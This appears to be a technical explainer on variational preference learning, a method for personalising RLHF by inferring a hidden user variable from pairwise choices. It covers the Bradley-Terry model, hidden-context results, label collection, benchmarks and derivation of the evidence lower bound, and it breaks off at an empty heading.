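# Variational preference learning: inferring a hidden user variable from pairwise choices

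## Why one reward function cannot fit users who disagree

Variational preference learning (VPL) is a method for training an AI system on the preferences of people who want different things. Poddar, Wan and colleagues proposed it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting chatbots, and some robots, to human judgement. RLHF ordinarily learns one measure of quality and applies it to everybody, even when people disagree. VPL instead infers a hidden variable for each person from a few of their choices and uses it to score responses.

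### Learning a reward from choices

RLHF begins with preference labels, each recording which of two responses (in robotics, two behaviours) a person preferred. Developers collect choices because people find them much easier to give than calibrated scores. They use many labels to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a number, its reward, so that preferred responses score higher. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the system that produces the responses, until its output earns high reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

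A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons connects rewards to labels. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) starts from an equivalent form, in which each response has a positive strength, equal to e raised to its reward, and its chance of winning is proportional to that strength.

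Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. For a single pair that many people have compared, the fitted gap is the number whose σ equals the share of people who chose A.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer a detailed answer to a short one, with a reward gap of +2, and the other 40% prefer the short one, with a gap of −2. Poddar and colleagues open with a realistic case of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a manual analysis of examples on which annotators had split, found frequent disagreement over length, as well as over format and when a chatbot should refuse.

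Users who like detail pick the detailed answer with probability 0.881, and users who like brevity pick it with probability 0.119. If 60% of the pooled labels come from users who like detail, the detailed answer wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576 of the time. A single reward function fitted to these labels gives the detailed answer a reward about 0.31 higher than the brief one, the gap that solves σ(gap) = 0.576. The actual gap is about 2 for users who like detail and −2 for users who like brevity.

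The fitted model scores the detailed answer higher for everyone. It matches 88% of the labels from the larger group and 12% of those from the smaller one, or 58% overall. A model given each user's group would match 88% overall. The fitted model's average log-loss per label (the negative log of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.681, compared with 0.693 for assigning each answer a probability of 0.5 and 0.365 for a model given the group. So the pooled model has learned almost nothing about any individual, and more labels of the same kind will only make its estimate of the reward difference, 0.31, more precise. A policy that simply maximises this reward will give everyone the detailed answer.

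### Noise and disagreement

BTL does allow for people who contradict themselves. One way to derive it is to assume that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes from this derivation that labels determine the reward gap only relative to the size of the errors, so a gap of 2 may come from a careless person with strong tastes or a careful one with mild tastes.

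Noise is one person choosing inconsistently around a single set of rewards. Multi-modality is the situation in the chatbot example, where the population contains groups with different rewards and the distribution of tastes has more than one peak. The two can look identical in pooled data. A detailed answer would also win 57.6% of the time if every user had a reward gap of 0.31 and chose inconsistently. Asking the same person the same question twice helps tell the two apart. The two answers match 51% of the time if everyone has a gap of 0.31 and each answer is an independent draw, compared with 79% if the population is split as in the chatbot example. One label per person can't reveal this difference, so VPL needs several labels from each user.

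A BTL model can reproduce the pooled choice rate for a single pair of responses, but it may not be able to reproduce all the pairwise rates among three. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that some mixtures of BTL users have choice rates that no single BTL model can produce. The rewards in another of their examples illustrate this. Half the users give responses X, Y and Z the rewards 6, 1 and 2, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 2. In the pooled labels, X and Y are nearly tied (X wins 49.8% of the time), and Y beats Z 63% of the time. Any BTL model that fits those two rates must predict that X beats Z about 63% of the time too, but X actually beats Z 86% of the time because both groups prefer it to Z.

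Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a BTL model fits if and only if the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h. The odds of A beating C must then equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. When the condition fails, maximum likelihood returns the BTL model nearest in KL divergence to the true choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training gives no error message in that case, and the resulting reward model looks like any other.

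Real noise is also less regular than Gumbel errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one annotator scored nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and one annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so their errors do not simply cancel out.

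These are ratings, not pairwise choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task. But the problem affects any personalised method, because none can infer a stable user variable from labels that change from week to week. They also point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may label with perfect consistency. VPL would presumably encode that as a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might have removed it.

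### What a pooled reward model computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derived what a single reward model learns from pooled labels. They define hidden context as any information that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity when developers merge everyone's labels, the criterion the annotator had in mind, and the day of the week if it affects the choice.

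Shirali and colleagues' main theorem is that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly, a BTL reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. In the example with X, Y and Z, they compute Borda counts of about 0.62 for X and 0.55 for Y, so X ranks first even though its average reward is 4.5 and Y's is 5. Removing Z from the comparisons puts Y ahead of X, although nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed and Z was no one's favourite.

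So the learned ranking depends on which other responses are in the dataset, even with unlimited data. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and varied how often each answer option appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 of the questions, and the top-ranked option could change for 136.

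Borda count also depends on how often a response wins and largely ignores how much the win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot most of whose users come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled reward model scores such information lower. This makes the chatbot a little more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of advice they need to pay for college.

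In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response (reward 1 against 0.5) and 10% find it offensive (reward −10 against 0.5). The average reward favours the inoffensive response, but the Borda count favours the offensive one, 0.53 to 0.47. They also describe three equal groups judging summaries, where one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count, though only the group with the mild preference ranks them first.

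Pooling is harmless when hidden context behaves like noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical requirement is met. A taste for brevity violates independence, because a person who likes one short answer more than average will tend to like other short answers more than average too.

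A better algorithm cannot fix this using the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice when the labels are anonymous. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much real users can lose when a policy serves a "mythical" user whose utility best explains everyone's labels. They measure the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers. Their bounds depend on k, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. With one comparison per user, every method has a ratio of roughly k/2 or worse on some population. RLHF's worst case is at least about k, and it can grow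 exponentially in k when training also keeps the policy close to the original model, as it normally does. These are theoretical worst cases, not estimates for any deployed chatbot.

Extra information can reveal the average preference of users who disagree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times because people tend to decide faster when they care more. Under a standard psychological model of choice, this lets them recover the population's average preference from anonymous labellers who each make one choice. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, have each user compare the same pair repeatedly. They show that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility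 to be detected.

Recovering the true average may be the right goal for a system that must treat everyone alike, and Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as areas where a common policy may be preferable anyway. In the chatbot example, however, the true average gap is +0.4, so a chatbot trained with a reward model that recovered it perfectly would still give detailed answers to the 40% of users who dislike them.

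### Estimating the spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the model returns a distribution of rewards for each response and not a single number. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance v. When someone prefers A to B, the training loss is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)) ),

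where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people agree that A is better, the model can fit the labels with a wide gap in means and small variances. If they split, larger variances pull the predicted probability back towards one half. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities over a fixed grid of reward values.

They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators labelled half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, so the labelling criterion is the hidden context. They computed r², the share of variation in reward that the response accounts for, with the rest due to hidden context. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. The grid version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² on the combined data, as one would hope, but their values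 differ so much that r² on its own is a poor measure of how much a population disagrees.

The spread can be used to score responses more cautiously. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses). Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution, so that a response some annotators would hate gets a low score. With the grid version, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement on jailbreak prompts came from the cautious scoring, since the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one without it.

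A distribution of rewards across users doesn't identify what a given user wants, which is the objection Poddar and colleagues raise. In the chatbot example, the reward gap has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96 across users, which indicates that people disagree. But the mean and variance would be the same whether Ana likes detail and Ben likes brevity or the other way round, so the prediction for Ana would be the same too. A grid with two peaks would not help either, since nothing in it assigns Ana to a peak. The loss also adds v(A) and v(B) with no covariance term, which treats the two rewards as independent draws. The model cannot use Ana's choice on one question as evidence about her choice on the next.

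### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar and colleagues make the missing information a variable. They write z for the user variable, an unobserved vector that stands for what distinguishes one user's preferences from another's. The reward becomes r(A, z), and BTL now applies to one user at a time:

P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

BTL can still account for inconsistent choices through σ, while z accounts for disagreement between users. Nobody observes z, so the method works with probability distributions over it. The prior is the distribution before seeing any of a user's labels, and the posterior is the distribution afterward. In the chatbot example, z has only two values, and the prior is 60% for detail and 40% for brevity. Suppose a new user picks a short answer. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that choice (0.119 for detail, 0.881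 for brevity) and rescales, giving a posterior of 83% for brevity. The predicted chance that this user picks the detailed answer next time falls from 58% to 25%. A second short choice raises the posterior for brevity to 97%.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Here it is 0.39 after one label and 0.78 after two. In VPL the user variable has many dimensions and no one specifies the groups in advance, so applying Bayes' rule exactly is intractable. Instead, a network called the encoder approximates the posterior. The training objective, the evidence lower bound, is a term for how accurately labels are predicted minus a penalty for the approximate posterior's KL divergence from the prior.

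Developers can condition a reward model on a user in simpler ways than inferring a vector. They can put the user's past choices in the prompt and let the model generalise from them; *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few such examples. They can give the model a written profile, such as "prefers short answers". Or they can train a few reward functions shared by all users and describe each user by a set of weights on them, such as 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail.

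Any of these alternatives would work for the chatbot example, because there is only one thing to learn about each user and it is easy to name. VPL is worth using only if it predicts preferences better than the alternatives when tastes are harder to describe, without needing more labels than a real user is willing to give.

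## Collecting labels that can reveal a user's preferences

VPL infers a user's tastes from a context set, a handful of preference labels that all came from that user. Poddar and colleagues describe this set as the only thing VPL requires beyond ordinary RLHF data, and as easy to supply when each annotator labels a batch of pairs. Often the dataset needs only an extra column for an anonymous annotator number, but without that column even a large dataset can't be used for VPL.

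### Two labels from the same person

Repeated labels from each user can distinguish a population whose members disagree with each other from one whose members choose inconsistently. The difference is easier to detect when tastes are strong. Suppose half of all users choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. With one label per user, users choose A half the time overall, just as they would if everyone chose at random.

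If we ask each user the same question twice, their two labels match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the divided population and 0.5 in the indifferent one. Fifty users are enough to tell the populations apart with some confidence, since the match rates differ by 32 percentage points and the standard error is at most about 7.

Two labels per user can't distinguish the divided population from a third one in which 32% of users always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% choose at random. In both populations, a user's two labels match 82% of the time. A third label doesn't help, because all three match 73% of the time in both. Four labels do distinguish them, but the difference is small: all four match 65.6% of the time in the divided population and 68.5% in the third. In general, n labels per user on one question determine the first n moments (mean, variance and so on) of the distribution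 of choice probabilities. Finding out what kinds of user exist therefore takes more labels per person than finding out whether users differ at all.

The labels in a real context set are usually about different questions. They work the same way as long as the user's preferences carry over from one question to another, as a preference for short answers does.

### What anonymous labels leave open

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of the first part of this example. They study the variance across users of the reward gap between two responses, which is zero if everyone has the same gap and large if the population is split. They show that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance without information about annotators (Proposition 5.2). An M-estimator picks its parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all neural-network training does, and a consistent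 one converges on the right answer as the data grow. The result assumes that each user's choice probabilities depend on that user's reward gaps.

Pairs of labels from the same person get around the problem, and the two labels can be about different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict how likely a user is to give any particular combination of answers. They then apply it to the same question asked twice. Write J₁ for the probability that a user picks A both times and J₂ for the probability of picking A and then B. Their estimate of the variance is

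V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ)²,

where Δ is the average reward gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. In the divided population J₁ is 0.41, J₂ is 0.09 and Δ is 0, which gives V = 0.16 / 0.0625 = 2.56. The users' actual reward gaps are +2.2 and −2.2, with a variance of 4.83. The formula treats σ as a straight line around the average, so it underestimates the spread when people disagree strongly. It serves its purpose in their paper, which is to correct direct preference optimisation so that one shared policy comes closer to maximising average reward, but it would be a poor measure of how much there is to gain from personalising.

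Votes can also split because some people have no preference, or find the two responses incomparable, and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers this case and describes each question with three numbers. With a choice of A scored as +1 and a choice of B as −1, μ is the average answer, and τ is the variance of users' individual averages, which measures persistent disagreement. α is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

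Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. They are compatible with any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for each such α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². An even split (μ = 0) could come from identical users who choose at random, from two camps with firm, opposite opinions, or from users who don't care either way. A developer should personalise only in the second case.

Asking people the same question twice identifies τ. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. In the divided population those rates are 50% and 18%, so τ is 0.64. Offering a "no preference" option identifies α. Developers need both, because repeated forced choices can't distinguish an indifferent person from an inconsistent one, and a "no preference" option doesn't show whether people who chose would choose the same way again.

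These results assume that each user has a stable type, that repeated answers are independent given the type, and that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either response. The independence assumption seems the most doubtful, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make τ look larger than it is. The third assumption is optimistic too, since a habit of picking whichever response comes first would distort even μ.

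Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data. They used a simple rule to decide, for each question, whether to average the labels, personalise or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per question, the rule did little better than chance. It became reliable only after they added both repeated labels and answers with a "neither" option, at most 64 of each. Their formal guarantee of classifying a single question correctly with 95% probability requires far more data, about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,000 ordinary labels when τ and α are each 0.2 away from the decision thresholds. Few developers could collect that many labels for every question, so the method is realistic only for a small calibration set.

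In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) assume that annotators differ in ways nobody has recorded. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary labels from pairwise comparisons can mix signals from different groups that no one can separate without additional structure, which is a reason to collect ternary or otherwise richer feedback.

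Suppose half of users rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if each user's ranking were random, so isolated comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. If users rank all three responses at once, B always comes second when users are split between the two rankings, but only a third of the time when rankings are random. A user's answers to all three pairwise questions provide the same information as their ranking, as long as the dataset keeps those answers together.

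### Response times

The response-time method of Echenique and colleagues models a person's leaning between A and B as a random walk whose average speed v equals the difference in utility. The person chooses A if the walk hits +b first and B if it hits −b first. If we ignore the response time, this model reduces to BTL with a reward gap of 2bv.

With a threshold of b = 1, an indifferent user takes one unit of time on average, and a user who chooses A with probability 0.9 or 0.1 takes 0.73. If b is known, the average response time would therefore separate the divided population from the indifferent one with a single label per user. But an indifferent population with b = 0.85 would also average 0.73, so the method has to estimate b too. It uses the fastest responses for this, since their frequency depends mainly on b.

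The proofs require v to be bounded and every user to have the same b. This fits poorly when some people need less evidence than others before they choose, or when a long answer takes time to read before any deciding starts. The paper discusses adjustments for both. A bigger limitation for VPL is that the method recovers an average preference, which doesn't show who holds which view. A VPL encoder could perhaps also take response times as input, but Echenique and colleagues did not try this. Their real data came from people choosing between sooner and later rewards, and they note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

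### How many labels each user must give

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives a minimum number of comparisons per user for one model of taste. Each item is a point described by d numbers. Each user has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. All users share one way of measuring distance, called a metric, which the developer also has to learn.

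Canal and colleagues first suppose that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other. Even then, each user must give at least d answers, and K users together must give at least D + dK, where D = d(d + 1)/2 is the number of unknowns in the metric. With d = 10, a single user would need to give at least 65 answers, while a hundred users would need to give at least 1,055 between them, an average of about 10.6 each. Adding users shrinks each one's share of the D answers needed to learn the metric to almost nothing, but every user must still give at least d answers.

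Real labels show only which item the user chose, and are sometimes wrong, so an accurate estimate will generally take more of them. The paper proves error bounds for noisy binary labels, and these bounds improve when the metric has a simpler, low-rank form. The pairs also have to differ in enough ways, because the theorem requires each user's comparisons to span all d dimensions, and a hundred pairs that differ only in length span only one.

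*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related difficulty, which it calls preference attribution. A label does not indicate whether the user liked what the chosen response said or how it was written. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every pair, collecting more labels won't show whether the user cares about accuracy or length.

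VPL may need fewer labels than the ideal-point model suggests. Its user variable has 512 or 1,024 dimensions in the language experiments, but if real tastes fall into a few clusters, the encoder only has to identify which cluster a person belongs to. Even then, N binary answers can distinguish at most 2^N types, so four types need at least two labels. In one of Poddar and colleagues' robotics tests, users rank five places to put a bowl, and telling apart all 120 possible rankings would take at least seven labels. A simulated dataset with two or four types can't show whether people's tastes in chatbot responses actually cluster.

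### Informative and uninformative questions

These minimums assume that every question helps. A label changes the posterior over z only if different users would give it with different probabilities. If every user picks A 95% of the time, neither answer is evidence about z.

A question can help distinguish two types of user even if both usually prefer the same response. Suppose one type picks A 95% of the time and the other picks it 60% of the time. The second type is then eight times as likely to pick B, so a developer would learn a lot about a user's type from a choice of B, but very little from the more common choice of A.

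In Poddar and colleagues' simulated kitchen, some users wanted the robot to sort objects by function and others by material. Some objects went in the same place either way, so questions about them were uninformative and left the posterior wide. Accuracy rose with the number of questions, which they attribute to a longer context set being more likely to include an informative one.

A developer can select questions for the context set rather than drawing them at random. A pilot group can answer a common set of questions, some of them twice, to find those with high τ, which divide people consistently. The developer can also choose each question for a new user based on that user's earlier answers. Pairs on which everyone agrees waste space in a context set, but they still belong in the training data because they teach the reward model what all users want, such as an answer that addresses the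 question.

### Simulated users

Most tests of VPL use simulated users, and their design affects how impressive a given accuracy is. For the Pets dataset, Poddar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of four animals. The two types of simulated user both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. Only one of the six possible comparisons between animals therefore distinguishes the types. Four comparisons drawn at random would include no dog-cat pair 48% of the time, so Poddar and colleagues used only dog-cat pairs in the context sets, with one to four pairs in each.

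A reward model that ignores the user can still get the other five comparisons right, so a high average can hide a complete failure to personalise. The BTL baseline scored 94.9% on the full dataset but 63.3% on the dog-cat pairs alone, where it beat 50% only because one type was more common.

UF-P-2 comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores chatbot responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. One simulated user always picks the response with the higher helpfulness score, and the other picks the one with the higher honesty score. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or were undecided, which left about 4,000 of 64,000 pairs. The two users make opposite choices on each remaining pair, so a model that ignores the user can match only one of them. The BTL baseline's 49.8% accuracy is almost a direct result of this filter. It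 doesn't show how well ordinary reward models would predict these users' choices on the full dataset, because a user variable would have added little on most of the discarded pairs.

For UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues used all four qualities as user types and removed a pair only if all four types preferred the same response. About 7,500 pairs remained for each type. Some of these pairs can't distinguish between two given types, which makes the test harder and somewhat more realistic.

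In both versions the context questions come from a fixed pool of 100 in the GPT-2 experiments and 16 in those with Llama 2, a larger model. UF-P-2 uses eight for each prediction and UF-P-4 uses between two and eight. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey that new users would fill in, and they list preferences that arise naturally in conversation as a goal for future work. A survey is a reasonable way to build a product, but 16 questions give only 32 question-answer combinations, and in UF-P-2 each combination belongs to exactly one user type. An encoder could memorise all 32 without learning to recognise honesty in an unfamiliar pair. *CoPL* (2025), which describes a later method, infers each user's preferences from every available pair instead of a fixed pool.

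UF-P-4 has another potential weakness. After the first filter, Poddar and colleagues removed from each type's data the pairs to which that type gave equal scores. A pair that ties on honesty but not on helpfulness would stay in the helpfulness user's data but be removed from the honesty user's. If each type's context questions come from its own filtered data, the choice of questions reveals the type, and a model could score well without using the labels. For example, if 30% of one type's questions were missing from another's pool, a context set of eight from the first type would include at least one of them 94% of the time.

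UF-P-2 avoids this problem because both types keep the same pairs. For UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues don't specify whether the four types share a pool, either in the paper or in the data-generation instructions released with their code. Anyone who uses the dataset can check by training a classifier to predict the type from the context questions with the labels removed. If the four types are equally common and the questions don't reveal the type, the classifier should be right about 25% of the time.

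In PersonalLLM, each prompt comes with eight responses, and ten reward models have scored every response, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes. Each simulated user is a weighted mix of the ten reward models rather than one of a fixed set of types, so users can differ by degree and agree on many pairs. If each answer revealed the exact reward gap, recovering the ten weights would take about ten answers, by the same counting argument as for ideal points.

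This design suits methods that describe each user by weights on shared reward functions, because its simulated users are built that way. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 suit methods that sort users into clusters, because their users are built as clusters. A mixture of ten reward models may also leave out some people's tastes, since developers usually train reward models on pooled labels, which can average those tastes away.

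### Real users

Ryan and colleagues assembled a benchmark from two collections of real users' choices. In PRISM, people from many countries held five or six conversations with various chatbots, often on values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. In Chatbot Arena, visitors asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous models.

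They then applied three filters. They kept users with at least five pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to rate how much room each query left for personal taste, and kept the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed most.

| | PRISM, filtered | Chatbot Arena, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 723 | 131 |
| Users for training / validation / testing | 280 / 65 / 378 | 23 / 19 / 89 |
| Preference pairs | 16,705 | 1,338 |
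| Median pairs per user | 22 | 7 |
| Median distinct queries per user | 14 | 6 |

The original Chatbot Arena data had 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each, and only 1% of the users passed the filters. That is discouraging for any method that learns from choices people make in passing. The 23 training users are also too few to show much about how people vary, and accuracy figures on the 89 test users have margins of error of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

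PRISM is much larger, but its median of 22 pairs overstates how much each person contributed. If a user rates replies A, B and C, the ratings produce three pairs, but when A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A beats C. The cut-off for small differences is also low, given the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM ratings. Keeping pairs on which AI judges disagree may let in more noise, since judges can disagree because tastes differ or because the two replies are about equally good.

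Users in both collections wrote their own prompts, so they can't be compared on a common set of questions. Their prompts may also reveal their tastes. Unlike a leak in UF-P-4, this information is legitimate to use, because new users of a real chatbot will also bring their own topics. Researchers who want to know how much a model learned from the labels still need to measure the prompts' contribution separately.

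### A checklist for collecting data

- Store an anonymous annotator number with every label, along with the response time and the order in which the two responses appeared.
- Spend the budget on depth. A thousand people who give ten labels each can support VPL, and ten thousand people who give one each cannot.
- Ask some people the same question again after a few days, with the responses in the opposite order, so that memory and a habit of picking the first response have less influence.
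- Offer a "no preference" option, at least on a calibration set.
- Have everyone answer a small common set of questions, to find those that divide people consistently. Add questions that vary from user to user so that the encoder can't memorise a list.
- Choose pairs that differ in several ways, and make sure that length does not always go together with accuracy.
- Keep pairs on which users agree in the training data, and report accuracy on agreed and disputed pairs separately.
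- Reserve some users, and some context questions, entirely for testing.
- If the users are simulated, give every type the same questions and run the classifier test with the labels removed.

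## Building and training the encoder and reward model

VPL trains the encoder and the reward model together. Nobody can supply the correct z for a user, so both networks learn only from how well the reward model's scores predict that user's choices.

### The likelihood of one user's labels

Suppose a user has labelled N pairs. Write Aᵢ for the response the user chose in pair i, Bᵢ for the other one, and D for all N labels. If we knew z, BTL would give the probability of each label, and the probability of them all would be the product

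p(D | z) = ∏ᵢ σ(r(Aᵢ, z) − r(Bᵢ, z)).

We don't know z, so we have to average over the prior p(z):

p(D) = ∫ p(z) p(D | z) dz.

The product sits inside the integral because all of a user's labels depend on the same value of z. In the chatbot example, where 60% of users like detail and 40% like brevity, a random user picks the short answer twice with probability 0.6 × 0.119² + 0.4 × 0.881² = 0.319. Averaging over z separately for each label would instead give 0.424² = 0.180, the probability that two users chosen independently both pick the short answer.

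Maximum likelihood would choose the reward function that maximizes the sum of log p(D) over users. With two types of user, the integral p(D) is a sum of two terms and is easy to compute. But in the language experiments of Poddar and colleagues, z has at least 512 continuous dimensions and r is a neural network, so the integral has no formula. A grid with only two points per dimension would need about 10¹⁵⁴ evaluations. Random draws from the prior don't help much either, because most fit this user's choices poorly and the estimate depends on the few that fit well. The exact posterior, p(z) p(D | z) / p(D), can't be computed either, because its denominator is the same integral.

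### Deriving the evidence lower bound

VPL's encoder produces an approximate posterior, q(z | D). This is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z (not to be confused with the logistic function σ(x)). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns it into an average over q:

log p(D) = log E_q[ p(D | z) p(z) / q(z | D) ].

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

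log p(D) ≥ E_q[ log p(D | z) ] − KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) ).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term is the average log-probability of the user's labels when z is drawn from the encoder, and it is higher when the encoder favours values of z that explain the choices. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. The two sides differ by exactly the KL divergence from q to the true posterior given by Bayes' rule, so raising the bound by changing q, with the reward model fixed, brings q closer to that posterior.

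The chatbot example is small enough to check this. A user has picked one short answer, so log p(D) = log 0.424 = −0.858. Here are three possible outputs of the encoder:

| Probability q gives to "likes brevity" | Prediction term | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the prior) | −1.327 | 0 | −1.327 |
| 83% (the exact posterior) | −0.464 | 0.394 | −0.858 |
| 100% | −0.127 | 0.916 | −1.043 |

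After a single observation, a distribution that is certain of the user variable predicts the label best, but its KL divergence from the prior is large enough to outweigh that gain. The exact posterior has the highest ELBO, which equals log p(D).

In practice, developers multiply the KL term by a weight, β. The best possible q is then proportional to p(z) p(D | z)^(1/β), which is the posterior we would get by counting every label 1/β times. With β = 0.5, one choice of a short response would move the encoder to 97% for brevity, the figure Bayes' rule gives after two such choices. A β below 1 therefore makes the encoder more confident than Bayes' rule justifies, though it may still predict well.

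Using a normal distribution for q limits how well it can match the true posterior. If a user's labels rule out most tastes but leave two very different ones, the true posterior may have two peaks. A normal distribution has only one, so q must either spread across both peaks or fit only one of them.

### One training step

A training step goes as follows.

1. Sample a user, then a context set and a target pair from that user's labels.
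2. Run the context set through the encoder to get μ and σ.
3. Draw a vector ε of standard normal noise and set z = μ + σε, dimension by dimension.
4. Score both responses in the target pair with this same z.
5. Compute the prediction loss, −log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)), where A is the response the user chose.
6. Add β times the KL divergence. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, this divergence is ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), summed over the dimensions of z.
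7. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the total.

The third step matters because gradients can't pass through a random draw. Writing z as a fixed function of μ, σ and separately drawn noise (the reparameterisation trick) lets gradients of the prediction loss reach μ and σ, so the encoder can be trained on that loss.

Suppose z has one dimension, and the encoder returns μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.5 for a user who likes detail. A noise value of −0.4 gives z = 1.0. If the reward model scores the detailed answer 2 and the short one 0, the prediction loss is 0.127. The KL divergence is 1.04, so it accounts for most of the total loss when β = 1 and very little when β = 0.01.

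The right value of β also depends on how often the training loop counts the KL term. In the ELBO, a user with eight labels has eight prediction terms but only one KL term. A loop that scores one label at a time and adds the full KL term each time would need β = 1/8 to match the ELBO, so a β below 1 doesn't necessarily depart from the theory.

In Poddar and colleagues' pseudocode for the general method, the reward model predicts the same batch of labels that the encoder received as input. This matches the derivation, but it means the encoder can pass the labels through z without learning anything about the user's taste. Their language experiments avoid most of this risk by drawing the context from a separate pool and predicting the label on a new pair. The objective then favors a z that helps predict labels on other pairs, as a deployed system must do.

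### How z has to enter the reward

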